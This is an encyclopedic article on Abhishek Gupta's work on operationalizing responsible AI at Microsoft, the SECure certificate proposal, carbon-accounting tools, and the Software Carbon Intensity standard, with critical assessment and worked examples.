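# Abhishek Gupta's work on responsible and sustainable AI

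## Engineering practice and AI ethics at Microsoft, 2017–2021

Abhishek Gupta (1992–2024) was a machine learning engineer who worked on how organizations can build ethical principles for AI into their engineering and management, and how they can measure the carbon emissions of AI and other software. Gupta grew up in India, moved to Montreal in 2012 to study computer science at McGill University, graduated in 2015 and went to the telecommunications company Ericsson to work on cybersecurity and machine learning. Gupta then joined Microsoft as a machine learning engineer in the Commercial Software Engineering group (CSE) and served on that group's Responsible AI Board. In May 2018 Gupta launched the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a non-profit that grew out of public meetups in the city through 2017. Gupta was later Director for Responsible AI at Boston Consulting Group, and died in India on 30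 September 2024, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *In Memoriam* (2024).

Responsible AI is the practice of building and running AI systems so that they meet stated ethical, legal and social requirements. Gupta (2019), in *Reflections from Microsoft’s Ignite The Tour*, used the example of a phone that unlocks by recognizing its owner's face. If it works well for some kinds of faces and badly for others, it fails a fairness requirement and loses customers. Operationalizing a principle such as fairness means turning it into named tasks, tools, checks and responsibilities inside an organization. A restaurant operationalizes "our food is safe" when it assigns one cook to read the fridge thermometer every morning and the manager to throw out the fish if the reading is too high.

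Describing the work on carbon requires three terms. Operational emissions are the greenhouse gases from generating the electricity that a system uses while it runs. Embodied emissions come from making and disposing of the hardware, and most of a laptop's occur before it is first used. Grid carbon intensity is the number of grams of CO2-equivalent emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity, and it varies by place and time. A dishwasher cycle that uses one kilowatt-hour could cause 50 grams of emissions on one grid and 600 grams on another.

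### The engineering group and its review board

Gupta's interest in AI ethics predates the Microsoft job. In a 2021 podcast interview with Alteryx, a data analytics company, Gupta traced it to the first AI for Good Global Summit, which a United Nations agency held in Geneva in 2017. European delegates there were preparing for the EU's new privacy law, and Gupta saw that machine learning's need for data would conflict with it. A conversation with a bioethicist about informed consent suggested that other fields had already faced many of the same problems. By September 2017, according to Gupta's list of talks, Gupta was presenting a framework for the ethical development of AI at the Montreal AI Symposium. An older version of Gupta's website lists workshops at McGill in 2017 and 2018 titled "Ethical Development of AI: A Practical Approach".

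CSE built software with outside organizations. In 2019, Gupta described its work as developing solutions with Microsoft's partners to their toughest technical problems; a later BCG biography refers to Microsoft's biggest customers instead of its partners. The group therefore encountered AI ethics while building specific systems for specific clients on a deadline.

The board, which Gupta called the AI Ethics Review Board in 2019, advised the department. Teams submitted any project that used AI in any capacity, and a committee of experts reviewed it against Microsoft's principles before work began. In his account, Gupta does not say how many projects the board reviewed, name its other members, or describe a case in which it changed or rejected a project. Since the board was advisory, it is also unclear what happened when a team disagreed with it.

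Microsoft's *Responsible AI in ISE*, an engineering handbook page, describes some of the procedure, though the available copy dates from 2024, after Gupta had left. ISE seems to be a later name for CSE, since the software index Ecosyste.ms lists the handbook under the CSE name and attributes it to an ISE team. Every machine learning project in ISE goes through an assessment that starts while the project is still a prospect. The team answers written questions about whether simpler technology would do, which groups the system affects, whether a person can step in or reverse a decision, and whether the model influences consequential decisions, such as blocking people from jobs or loans. The team may redefine the problem in response, and it updates the document as the model moves towards production. How much of this the board already required in Gupta's time can only be inferred. Microsoft also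 runs a separate, company-wide review for sensitive uses, which its *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* divides into identification, assessment and mitigation.

### Many principles, few routines

In a 2020 interview with the Project Management Institute, a professional association, Gupta complained that the discussion of AI ethics was stuck on theory, posturing and settling vocabulary. He was more specific in the Alteryx interview a year later. The OECD's online observatory of AI policy held more than 100 documents of principles and guidelines, and he thought that they had largely converged but that an engineer with a deadline could do little with them. The number of documents made the problem worse, just as someone given 25 different diets tends not to start any.

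Engineers did have tools, and Gupta recommended several. One was Deon, a free program that generates ethics checklists, which he had adapted to produce a separate list for each stage of a project. Others in the field talked at length about SHAP and LIME, two methods for estimating how much each input contributed to a model's output. But general principles and specialized techniques both left unclear who should apply a technique, when, and what should happen if the result was bad. Gupta suspected that organizational constraints mattered at least as much as technical ones, and found that people in start-ups, large companies and academic laboratories all reported them.

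Gupta wanted AI ethics to follow the example of cybersecurity. Decades ago, a security team inspected software at the end of development; later, ordinary programmers learned to write secure code as they worked. Gupta argued that ethics should spread through a project in the same way, but with someone held to account at each point, since "if everybody's responsible, then nobody's responsible". He also treated security as part of AI ethics itself. If a team corrects a model for bias and an attacker then slips corrupted examples into its training data, the biased results can return and the team's earlier effort is wasted.

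Two of Gupta's 2021 talks, both for technical audiences, addressed the difficulty of putting AI ethics into practice. "Stasis in AI Ethics" was scheduled for half an hour on 8 August in the AI Village (2021) programme at DEF CON, a large hacker conference. According to the summary on Gupta's list of talks, it argued that the field had come to a standstill in applying its ideas to real situations. The Inclusive Design Research Centre's *Stasis in AI Ethics* entry attributes this to a disconnect between theoretical advances and their implementation. In November, Gupta posted "Turning the Gears: Organizational and Technical Challenges in the operationalization of AI Ethics", a keynote for the CAIP'21 conference.

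Gupta went further into the organizational side in a talk at Harvard Business School's technology conference that spring. According to Wright's (2021) *Abhishek Gupta on AI Ethics at the HBS Tech Conference (Keynote Summary)*, he attributed the lack of change in business partly to decision-makers being two steps away from the harm. His suggestions included a chief ethics officer with the power to change things rather than a token appointment.

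In *The Lab Notebook*, a set of slides for a data conference in May, Gupta (2021) urged data scientists to keep the kind of notebook that chemists keep. Software such as MLflow already logs the settings and results of each training run. In the notebook, the data scientist also records why the project exists, why the team discarded a variable, and which attempts failed. The data scientist reviews it at the start and end of each day and keeps it under version control, so that an auditor can later follow how the team arrived at its model. Unlike appointing a chief ethics officer, keeping a notebook costs almost nothing and needs nobody's permission.

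### Recommendations for builders, deployers and managers

*Green Lighting ML* (Gupta and Galinkin, 2020) presents the most technical version of the remedy. Gupta wrote the short paper with Erick Galinkin, then at the security company Rapid7, for a workshop at a major machine learning conference. It begins with data scientists handing a model to infrastructure engineers, who deploy it and focus on keeping it available. The engineers often know little about the model's weaknesses. An attacker might copy it by sending it many queries (model theft), reconstruct private training data from its outputs (model inversion), or feed it inputs designed to make it err (adversarial examples).

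Standard forms for documenting models and datasets already existed in 2020, but few teams used them. Gupta and Galinkin guessed that the forms took too much manual work for too little return, especially where nobody enforced them. As a substitute, they proposed adding security and ethics tests to continuous integration, which programmers already trusted. In continuous integration, a server reruns a program's tests whenever someone changes the code and shows a green or red light. The deploying engineer could then look for the green light before release. The model's builders would have to understand its risks and explain them to the people who will host it. The paper does not settle who writes the tests or who decides what counts as a pass.

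Gupta and Galinkin offer little evidence that burdensome paperwork causes companies to neglect machine learning security, or that a green light would fix the problem. They cite a survey by Microsoft researchers in which 22 of 28 companies did nothing to secure their machine learning systems, although 10 of the 28 were cybersecurity companies. The survey is good evidence of neglect, but it doesn't establish the cause or the remedy. Gupta and Galinkin call their explanation a hypothesis and leave building and testing a prototype to future work.

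Six months later, the same concern with friction appeared in advice to the US government. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body created by Congress, had issued recommendations on responsible AI for federal agencies. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute responded on 13 January with *Making Responsible AI the Norm rather than the Exception* (2021). Gupta's list of publications cites the report under Gupta's name alone, but the report credits the institute's staff and the participants in a public workshop, with Gupta as primary contact. It is therefore best read as group work led by Gupta.

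One of its recommendations is that agencies put a responsible AI template inside the project management software their teams already use. The template would show new items only as a project advanced, so engineers would answer questions about data while choosing data, and questions about monitoring when release was near. The completed templates would go into a shared exchange, tagged by field and technique, and other teams could subscribe to learn what had worked and what had failed.

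Another is for technical and product managers, who must decide where to spend limited effort. They would place each possible violation on a grid by likelihood and severity, and deal first with those that score high on both. Before release, the team would hold a pre-mortem to imagine the worst outcomes and plan against them. After the project, it would hold a post-mortem to check how well the practices had worked. The institute called the grid "empirically-driven", but the data were to come from the exchange, which did not yet exist, so the first teams to use the grid would have had to rely on their own judgment.

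### A hypothetical hiring model

Gupta's list for March 2021 includes a workshop on bias in candidate selection. This problem is a convenient test of these proposals. A hypothetical company wants to train a model on ten years of its own hiring decisions to rank job applications. The figures that follow are invented.

The team submits the project for review before starting any design work. The model affects who gets a job, so the reviewers ask whether a simpler method would do and whether a recruiter can overrule the ranking. In the pre-mortem, someone imagines that the model has learned to reject people with career breaks, many of them mothers. The product manager rates that risk 4 out of 5 for likelihood and 5 for severity. The risk of applicants stuffing their CVs with hidden keywords is rated 4 and 2, so the team addresses the career-break risk first.

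The template now shows its questions about data, and a data scientist finds that past recruiters did mark down gaps in employment. In the notebook she records her decision to remove the variable "months since last job" and the small loss of accuracy that results. But dates elsewhere in the CV still reveal the gap, and the automated test catches this. On a trial set of 1,000 men and 1,000 women with similar qualifications, the model shortlists 200 men and 130 women, a ratio of 0.65. The team has set the minimum at 0.8, so the light is red and the release is on hold. After further changes, the model shortlists 190 men and 160 women, a ratio of 0.84, and the light turns green.

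At the hand-off, the data scientist warns the infrastructure engineers about keywords hidden in CVs and about the personal data behind the model. The engineers strip invisible text from incoming CVs and limit how many queries each user can send. Once the system is live, a recruiter monitors the shortlists and can switch back to manual screening. The institute suggested adopting a measure used by engineers who run large websites, the time a team takes to recover from a failure. In this case, it would be the time from the first report of a biased shortlist to the release of a corrected model.

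The example also shows where the method is weak. Someone had to choose the ratio, the threshold and the definition of "similar qualifications", and different choices could have turned the light green at the first attempt. Gupta told the Project Management Institute that turning human wellbeing into numbers strips much of it away, and he warned in the Alteryx interview against treating ethics as box-ticking, which the test automates. The test saves the deploying engineer time only because someone else has already made the difficult judgment. It protects applicants only if a manager with a deadline cannot override it, and the test itself cannot ensure that, which is perhaps why Gupta kept returning to the subject of organizations.

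### How well the diagnosis stands up

The surplus of principles is easy to document, but the claim about what stops engineers from using them rests mainly on Gupta's experience at Microsoft and on conversations with practitioners. The report to the commission likewise cites "anecdotal observations". Gupta acknowledged this and asked the podcast's listeners to send case studies of teams that had tried a set of principles, especially those that had failed. Gupta and colleagues had also organized a workshop at the 2021 MLSys conference for researchers to present negative results.

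Microsoft's later practice supports part of the diagnosis. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, every AI initiative should undergo an impact assessment, and the ISE handbook ties its questions to stages of a project, much as Gupta wanted. This shows that a large company can turn principles into a routine. The handbook page lists questions but reports no results, so it doesn't show whether the routine makes systems fairer or safer. A natural test would be to compare teams that have such checks in their daily tools with teams that have only the written principles, but neither the 2020 paper nor the 2021 report did this.

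Gupta meant to gather the practical advice into a book, *Actionable AI Ethics*. CCA's *Abhishek Gupta* (2021), a biography from the Council of Canadian Academies, announced it in May 2021 as a hands-on guide, and the Alteryx interviewer expected it by the end of that year or early in the next. In October 2021, Sivek (2021), in *Principal Components*, still called it forthcoming. The book appears never to have come out, since Gupta's list of publications, which runs into 2022, omits it, and neither the BCG biography nor the institute's obituary mentions it. Much of what it might have contained is probably in the fifteen short articles he published in 2021 in the online magazine *Towards Data Science*, on subjects such as setting goals for a product, weighing trade-offs and building an ethics team.

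## Proposals to measure and certify AI's environmental cost, 2020–2021

Gupta treated carbon emissions much as he treated fairness. He thought engineers would act on them only if they could measure them during ordinary work and if a manager or customer cared about the result. He developed the idea in a June 2020 paper with two co-authors and in two articles of his own in 2021.

### SECure and its certificate

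In *SECure* (2020), Gupta, Camylle Lanteigne (Montreal AI Ethics Institute and McGill) and Sara Kingsley (Carnegie Mellon University) proposed a certificate that would show buyers an AI system's effects on the climate and society. They based it on LEED, a label for environmentally sound buildings. The certificate is one of the paper's four "pillars"; the other three are technical practices that it would reward.

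Compute-efficient machine learning means reaching nearly the same accuracy with less computation. Quantization, for example, stores the numbers inside a model less precisely, so the model can run on cheaper processors. Other methods shrink a model until it fits in a few kilobytes of memory. Using less computation would save electricity and let a student with a laptop do research that otherwise takes the budget of a large company or university.

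Federated learning moves training onto users' devices. Each phone trains a copy of the model on its owner's data and sends back only the changes to that copy, which a central server averages into a new version. The data stays on the phone, so there is no central store of it to leak or misuse.

Data sovereignty gives people control over who uses their data, for what purpose and for how long. It includes the right to withdraw, which is hard to honour because withdrawn data still influences a model already trained on it. In 2020 the only established way to remove that influence was to retrain the model. The pillar also covers Indigenous communities' demands that their data stay on their land.

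Gupta and colleagues proposed printing the scope of the review on the certificate itself. Certifiers ordinarily list the parts of a system they examined in a separate document, the statement of applicability, which buyers rarely see. A company could therefore have one component checked and put the certifier's public mark on the whole product. The proposed certificate would also expire quickly, because a model that keeps learning soon differs from the one the reviewer saw.

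Frequent renewal is expensive and favours large firms, so the team wanted software to do as much of the checking as possible. A common measurement standard would let several certifiers compete on price while keeping their results comparable. The wording had to make sense to lay buyers, and the team planned a survey to find out what those buyers wanted to know.

Gupta and colleagues promise a standardized metric for comparing hardware and software configurations, which is central to their proposal, but they give no formula and say they are still experimenting. They also do not explain how a certifier should weigh a gain in privacy against a rise in emissions. Federated learning shows that this conflict can easily arise.

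### The carbon cost of federated learning

The SECure paper suggests that federated learning might lower emissions if the devices run where electricity is clean. Gupta and colleagues conceded that a large data centre might be more efficient, and wrote that the point "still needs to be validated".

In *A First Look into the Carbon Footprint of Federated Learning*, Qiu, Parcollet and colleagues (2021) reported the first systematic test. They trained the same models to the same accuracy on a data-centre chip and on small low-power computers like those in cars and phones. Some of their results are below, in grams of CO2-equivalent. The data-centre figures assume the world-average overhead for cooling and other support, 0.67 kilowatt-hours for each kilowatt-hour of computing.

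| Task | Data centre, Australia | Federated, Australia | Data centre, France | Federated, France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small image set (CIFAR10) | 3.0 | 228 | 0.2 | 6.9 |
| Large image set (ImageNet) | 1,066 | 2,025 | 88 | 160 |
| Italian speech recognition | 338 | 330 | 28 | 22 |

Moving the ImageNet job from an Australian data centre to a French one would cut its emissions by 92%, while moving it to French devices would cut them by 85%. The saving therefore comes from the French grid, and federated training reduces it, although the 85% cut on its own seems to support the hope expressed in SECure. On the small image set, even the French devices emit more than twice as much as the Australian data centre.

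Federated training emits slightly less than data-centre training on Italian speech, but this advantage depends on the data centre having an average overhead of 0.67. With Google's reported overhead of 0.11, the French data centre emits 18.5 grams, again less than the devices.

Emissions from federated learning depend on energy, which is power multiplied by time, but the case for it usually starts from the low power draw of small devices. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?*, a 2025 paper on training with edge devices, for instance, compares 7.5 watts for such a device with 250 for a data-centre chip, and adds that phones need no industrial cooling. In the CIFAR10 test by Qiu and colleagues, however, ten small devices at a time took 39 minutes to match what one large chip did in 48 seconds, and used eleven times the energy.

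Measurements from real phones also support this. In *Green Federated Learning*, Yousefpour, Guo and colleagues (2023) studied Meta's production system as it trained a model to predict the next word a user types. The phones and their communication with the server caused about 97% of emissions. One run emitted 5 to 20 kilograms, about as much as producing a kilogram of chicken, and emissions differed by up to 200 times between settings that reached similar accuracy. The team also identified a basic obstacle to the hope expressed in SECure, which is that phones depend on their owners' local grids, whereas a company can build a data centre beside a wind farm.

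*Towards Sustainable Federated Learning via Carbon-Aware Client Selection* (2026) describes a method in which each device estimates the emissions from its own training and reports only that figure, which the server can use to select participants. This is close to SECure's idea, and it may well reduce the extra emissions from federated learning. On the evidence so far, though, federated learning is a privacy measure that usually increases emissions. A certificate that rewarded both privacy and low emissions would need a weighting between them, which SECure left out.

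### Whether buyers act on a label

Gupta and colleagues expected customers to choose certified systems partly because doing so would reflect well on the customers, as they thought buying electric cars and environmentally sound food had. Klesel and Messer (2026) tested a similar idea on 365 people in the UK in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*. Participants chose between two fictional language models, one with five stars for performance and one with three. The share who picked the weaker model was 4.7% when they saw only the stars and 39.3% when they also saw an energy grade like those on European fridges, F for the stronger model and B for the weaker.

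That is a large effect, but people who picked the efficient option reported lower satisfaction (a median of 5.33 against 6.00) and lower quality, even though both options were secretly the same model. Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect. Since participants chose for themselves, part of the gap could also reflect differences between the people who picked each option. The choice was also free and the session lasted about ten minutes, so the result is weak evidence about a company that must use what it buys for years.

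A real label has existed since February 2025, when Hugging Face's *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings* (2025) introduced ratings for 166 models across ten tasks. AI Energy Score runs each model on a standard chip with 1,000 inputs and records the chip's energy use. It divides the range from the lowest to the highest result into five equal bands, and models in the lowest band get five stars. The project recalculates the ratings about every six months, so an unchanged model can lose a star.

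The frequent updates and automatic tests resemble SECure's design, but the rating is far narrower. It covers the energy a model uses in operation and leaves out grid carbon intensity, hardware manufacturing, and the treatment of data and people.

The label has produced useful information. On the AI Energy Score leaderboard, the model with the highest energy use in one class of text models uses 23 times as much as the one with the lowest. Fortune (2025) reported the project's finding that models that reason at length before answering used 30 times more power on average than models without that ability or with it switched off.

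Its effect on purchases is much less clear. The models tested in December 2025 include downloadable ones from Microsoft, IBM and Tencent. Closed models are tested only if their developers volunteer them, and at the launch Hugging Face listed the closed models that millions of people use daily as a priority it had yet to reach. In 2026 Klesel and Messer found no standard label in common use across the industry. The most promising way to influence purchases may be AI Energy Score's sample contract clause for corporate buyers, which requires a supplier to disclose a score, because a purchasing department has more power than an individual chatbot user to insist on disclosure.

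### A roadmap for carbon-accounting tools

In *The current state of affairs and a roadmap for effective carbon-accounting tooling* (2021), published on a Microsoft developer blog on 7 June, Gupta discussed the tools that produce the reliable figures any certificate needs. Some were web pages where a developer who had trained a model entered the cloud provider, region, hardware type and number of hours, and received an estimate of emissions. Others, such as CodeCarbon, ran inside the developer's program, recorded its energy use and converted the total to CO2-equivalent.

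Gupta preferred code to web forms for the same reason he wanted ethics questions inside project management software. In *What Do We Need to Build More Sustainable AI Systems?*, an undated companion article for the Green Software Foundation, he described developers trying to reconstruct a machine's settings from memory and giving up on the forms after a few runs. Few people used either kind of tool, judging by download counts, ratings on the code-sharing site GitHub and his own conversations.

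He also noted that researchers disagreed on whether to count arithmetic operations, measured power or the whole life of the hardware. Most tools covered only training, although a model that answers millions of queries can emit as much in use as in training. The tools also gave developers a number without suggesting what to do about it. According to the companion article, only a few regions had detailed, real-time data on their grids, and cloud providers published too little for customers to make their own decisions.

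The roadmap recommended tools that fit into existing work, comparable metrics, claims outsiders can verify, standard reporting, and certification. Gupta saw progress on standards at the newly launched Green Software Foundation and proposed SECure as a first step toward certification.

More tools have become available since then, and Pathania, Bamby and colleagues (2025) compared 21 of them in *Calculating Software's Energy Use and Carbon Emissions*. The tools' estimates are still not easy to compare, however. *Counting Carbon* (2023) cites a study in which different tools gave significantly different estimates and consistently under-reported emissions. Pathania and colleagues explain that many tools read power use from registers inside the processor, which most cloud customers cannot access.

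Default values can also distort the result. If CodeCarbon has no figure for a location, it may assume the world average emissions of 475 grams per kilowatt-hour. *Quantifying the Carbon Emissions of Machine Learning*, Gupta's (2021) summary of another team's paper, gives 20 grams for Quebec, so the default would overstate emissions there by a factor of almost 24.

### The Gradient essay

Later in 2021 Gupta made a general case for sustainable AI in *The Imperative for Sustainable AI Systems*, which won the first essay prize of The Gradient, an online magazine about AI. He argued that AI's carbon emissions and the concentration of power in the field have a common cause, the pursuit of ever larger models. Such models need enormous amounts of computing and data, which cause emissions and which only rich organizations can afford. Those organizations then build better products, attract more users,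 collect more data and train still larger models. Research has a similar cycle, in which well-funded laboratories run more experiments, publish more and win more funding.

To show the scale of the emissions, Gupta repeated a famous claim that training one large language model could emit nearly as much carbon as five cars over their lifetimes. The claim goes back to a 2019 paper by Emma Strubell and colleagues, which estimated emissions of 284 tonnes for a neural architecture search, in which a computer tries many model designs to find a good one.

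In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) put the search's actual emissions at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower than Strubell's team had estimated and about one-eighteenth of a single car's lifetime emissions. Strubell's team had assumed that the search tested full-size models, when it used small stand-ins. That mistake made the energy estimate 18.7 times too high for an average organization, and Google's efficient equipment accounts for the rest of the gap. Press reports then added to the error by treating the estimate as the emissions from training each model, although developers run the search only once for a whole family of problems.

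Most of Patterson's co-authors worked at Google, which stood to benefit from a low number, but they also had the records that outsiders lacked. Gupta's essay cites their paper for a different point but still repeats the uncorrected claim, as do Pathania and colleagues four years later.

There is still reason to worry after the correction. Patterson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, emitted 552 tonnes, or nearly ten cars on the same scale. The famous figure was wrong about the case it described and too low for the largest models of its day. The figures from Patterson and colleagues also exclude embodied emissions.

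In the essay, Gupta also cited a study of speech recognition in which half of a model's training emissions came from the final 0.3 improvement in its word error rate, the share of words it gets wrong. He also reported a 30-fold gap in grid carbon intensity between the dirtiest regions of the United States and the cleanest in Canada.

Based on these figures, Gupta recommends that developers prefer smaller models where they suffice, or avoid AI where a simpler method works. He also recommends that they keep existing hardware busy, use specialized chips if the chips will be used long enough to justify making them, and consider federated learning. Training should also be carbon-aware, he argues, meaning that developers run it at times and in places where electricity is cleaner.

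Strong evidence supports choosing hardware and location carefully. In one example from Patterson and colleagues, a better model on Google's chips in an efficient Iowa data centre emitted 57 times less than the older model on ordinary chips in an average American data centre. Part of that reduction comes from crediting Google's purchases of clean power, a practice the Software Carbon Intensity standard later excluded.

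Gupta's June summary mentions the objection that if everyone moves to clean regions, the capacity left idle elsewhere may still cause emissions. Patterson and colleagues reply to a related worry, that running work in a green data centre merely pushes other work into dirtier ones. They point out that data centres have spare capacity and room to grow, and that demand for clean power pays for new wind and solar farms.

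The example is harder to reconcile with the argument about a common cause. Smaller models lower both emissions and the cost of entry, but moving a large model to a cleaner grid lowers only emissions. The biggest savings here also came from a company that designs its own chips and buys wind power. Patterson and colleagues note that others can rent such equipment. Renting, however, makes them depend on the firms whose dominance troubled Gupta.

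Gupta ends the essay by asking readers to spread the idea, for instance by requesting an environmental report with each conference paper; to install tools such as CodeCarbon to collect energy data; and to give carbon the same standing as a product's functional and business requirements. He thought this last step would often save money and would appeal to customers. He acknowledged that there was still no certificate or standard method for reporting the environmental impact of any software, let alone AI, and pointed to the Green Software Foundation, where he was leading work on one.

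## The Software Carbon Intensity standard, 2021–2026

The Green Software Foundation is an industry group whose members include Microsoft, Google and the Swiss bank UBS. When it formed in 2021, Gupta volunteered to co-chair its Standards Working Group with Henry Richardson, an analyst at WattTime, which supplies data on electricity grid emissions. The group wrote the Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) specification, a method for scoring software by the carbon it emits per unit of useful work.

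Companies already reported their carbon emissions, but usually as one annual total. The Green Software Foundation's *How do you measure software's carbon footprint?* explains that a developer could therefore spend weeks making code more efficient and see no change in the company's figure. The group chose a rate instead, such as grams per user or per request, because a developer's own work can lower it.

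### How the group wrote it

In an interview with Dissanayake in *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) Specification Project*, the co-chairs explained how the group developed the standard. Members met every week and kept drafts, agendas and notes on GitHub, where anyone could read and comment on them. A change started as an open discussion, then became a formal issue and finally a proposed edit to the text. The co-chairs tried to get every member to agree and held a vote only if that failed.

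The group released an alpha version for public comment in December 2021. Gupta and Richardson then named "a dearth of case studies" as their biggest barrier. Another barrier was the industry's attachment to the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the usual rulebook for corporate carbon reports. They thought the protocol was poorly suited to software.

The specification became ISO/IEC 21031:2024 in March 2024. According to the foreword to ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) specification* (2024), the Linux Foundation, which hosts the Green Software Foundation, prepared the text, and it was approved under the PAS procedure. In that procedure, an outside body submits a finished specification and national standards bodies vote on it. The Green Software Foundation says ISO approval usually takes five to seven years and credits its consensus process for taking less than three.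 The PAS procedure, which skips ISO's drafting stages, probably explains much of the difference.

Gupta's contribution is hard to separate from the group's. Hussain (2024), in *Honoring Abhishek Gupta*, credits his "tireless efforts" for the consensus, and Richardson recalled his care from the first day. Both colleagues were writing tributes just after his death, and neither said which parts of the text he drafted. The standard is best treated as group work that Gupta co-led. Gupta himself wrote an article explaining its aims, which is discussed below.

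### Calculating a score

The formula has two parts, one for the score and one for the hardware's share of it:

SCI = (E × I + M) per R

M = TE × (TiR / EL) × (RR / ToR)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| E | Energy that the software's hardware uses, in kilowatt-hours, including hardware held in reserve |
| I | Grid carbon intensity, in grams per kilowatt-hour |
| M | The software's share of the hardware's embodied emissions, in grams |
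| R | The functional unit, such as one user or one API call |
| TE | Total embodied emissions of the hardware |
| TiR | Time for which the software reserves the hardware |
| EL | Expected lifespan of the hardware |
| RR | Resources that the software reserves, such as virtual processors |
| ToR | Total resources of the hardware |

The Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) Specification* sets out five steps. A team first draws the boundary by deciding which components count as part of the software. It then picks the functional unit. For each component, it chooses between measuring real use and modelling it, for instance with a laboratory benchmark. It calculates a rate for every component and adds the rates. Finally, it reports the score with the boundary and the method.

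Suppose a company reserves a quarter of a server for one hour to answer 10,000 requests. The server has embodied emissions of 1,000 kilograms and lasts four years, or 35,040 hours. One hour's share is about 28.5 grams, and a quarter of that is 7.1 grams. The service uses 0.2 kilowatt-hours on a grid that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, which adds 80 grams. The total is 87.1 grams, or about 0.0087 grams per request.

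On a grid that emits 100 grams per kilowatt-hour, the electricity accounts for 20 grams and the score falls to about 0.0027. The hardware's share stays at 7.1 grams, so it makes up about a quarter of the total instead of a twelfth. If the company stays on the first grid and buys renewable energy certificates, the score remains 0.0087, because the specification excludes all market-based measures, meaning offsets, certificates and power purchase contracts.

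An SCI score can fall while total emissions grow. If the service handles ten times the requests with five times the energy and hardware, its score halves to about 0.0044, but the hour's emissions rise from 87 to 436 grams. The specification makes this clear by describing SCI as a score rather than a total. A team needs a rate to tell whether its changes work, because a total also reflects changes in demand, but warming depends on the total. Anyone could calculate the total by multiplying the score by the number of requests, but the specification doesn't require companies to publish that number.

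### The case studies

Texas State University tested the SCI score in 2022 on open language models as they answered questions, and judged it an effective measure of their carbon impact. According to the foundation, GPT-Neo 1.3B used 27% of the energy of GPT-J 6B, a model with more than four times as many parameters, and gave comparable answers. This is a useful argument for smaller models but weaker evidence for SCI, because simply counting kilowatt-hours would very probably rank the two models the same way on the same machines and grid.

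Accenture calculated 0.025 grams per API call for an application that received 890,000 requests a month, which implies a total of about 22 kilograms a month. The foundation describes it as a production application in one place and as an internal reference application on its *Measure What Matters* page. UBS applied the method to two on-premises applications, one for investment banking and one for asset management, and documented where a bank can find the necessary data.

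CAST, which sells software that scans code for wasteful patterns, reported the largest savings. It estimated that fixing ten faults in one application, which took four person-days, would save over 1,000 kilowatt-hours and 400 kilograms of carbon a year. These figures imply a grid that emits roughly 400 grams of carbon per kilowatt-hour, so the same repair would save less carbon on a cleaner grid. CAST also reported an average saving of 15.1% across 60 applications from its work with the Italian motorway operator Autostrade per l'Italia. These are CAST's own figures for its product, and an independent team would need to measure the applications before and after the repairs to confirm them.

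The companies in these studies belong to the foundation, and each measured its own software or a client's. The studies show that engineers can calculate a score with the data they have, but they don't test whether a customer could use scores to choose between rival products.

### Comparing one product with another

The main benefit Gupta promised was that consumers could choose the greenest software that met their needs. He wrote in *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI)* that the standard would make this possible by giving them "standardized and comparable information" about software in any industry.

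The specification makes this difficult because each team chooses its own functional unit and, largely, its own boundary. A buyer can't compare grams per user with grams per transaction. Even when the units match, the choice of boundary can determine the result. Suppose each request to the server above keeps a customer's phone busy for two minutes at 3 watts. The phone's electricity adds 0.04 grams per request, more than four times the server's entire score. The specification calls for including whatever contributes "significantly" and lists users' devices as optional, so two companies could reasonably make different choices.

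Gupta's answer was that companies should "show their work" so that others could see how they reached a number. That helps experts who have time to redo the calculation, but not ordinary buyers. Nobody is required to check the work. The foundation runs a self-certification programme, and its *Software Carbon Intensity for AI and EU AI Act Environmental Compliance* (2026) lists the lack of independent verification among the method's limits. Gupta's earlier proposal for a certificate, SECure, had included outside certifiers.

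The score is much better suited to comparing two versions of the same program. The specification requires the same method, boundary, unit and assumptions for the baseline and the changed version, so an error that affects both equally matters less.

### Marginal and average emissions

Gupta called the SCI approach "consequentialist". A consequentialist method measures how a decision changes emissions, whereas the Greenhouse Gas Protocol is attributional and divides existing emissions among the organizations responsible for them.

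For electricity, the two approaches can give very different numbers. On a windy night, wind turbines might supply 80% of a grid's power, with the rest coming from a gas plant that emits 500 grams per kilowatt-hour. The average intensity is then about 100 grams. But the turbines are already producing all they can, so if someone starts an extra job, the gas plant has to burn more fuel. The marginal intensity, the emissions from one additional kilowatt-hour, is therefore 500 grams. A developer who moves a job to that night because the average is low may not reduce emissions at all.

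The ISO edition has a clause headed "Location-based marginal carbon intensity". In version 1.1, the foundation renamed it "region-specific" and let teams use short-run marginal, long-run marginal or average figures. The foundation called the changes editorial in its release notes, which Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of sci* reproduces. On the windy night, however, the choice of figure would change the electricity part of a score fivefold.

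A practical argument for the change is that average figures are easier to get than marginal ones, and the specification promises that anyone can calculate a score without paying for data. But a team that uses the average no longer measures the consequences of its decisions, and Gupta preferred SCI to the existing rules because it measured them.

The hardware term raises a similar problem. In *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint*, a July 2026 paper from Amazon, Bashir, Grimaldi and colleagues argue that embodied emissions have already occurred when a scheduler decides where to run a job, so the decision can't change them. Suppose a job could run on either of two installed servers. The first would emit 80 grams from electricity and add a 7-gram hardware share, while the second would emit 72 grams and add a 20-gram share. SCI favours the first, at 87 grams against 92, although running the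 job on the second would emit 8 grams less. Including hardware still makes sense when a company decides how many servers to buy or how long to keep them, and Bashir and colleagues include it for reporting. A team that uses SCI to schedule jobs should probably compare only operational emissions.

### Clean-power contracts

The standard's most distinctive rule is that it excludes market-based measures. Gupta defended the rule as part of the consequentialist approach and said it gave more agency to the people who build and run software. A programmer can write faster code but can't sign a contract with a wind farm. If these measures counted, a company could also improve its score without changing the software.

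David Patterson, the Google engineer whose team corrected the five-cars estimate, argues for crediting some clean-power purchases in a post on the blog of SIGARCH, an association of computer architects. He agrees that the common "unbundled" certificate, which gives a company credit for clean power without the power itself, achieves little. A company can buy one from a distant producer and use it at any time that year. In 2023 such certificates covered 58% of Amazon's energy use and 53% of Microsoft's. Microsoft reported 8.1 billion kilograms of emissions by location and 0.4 billion after market-based measures.

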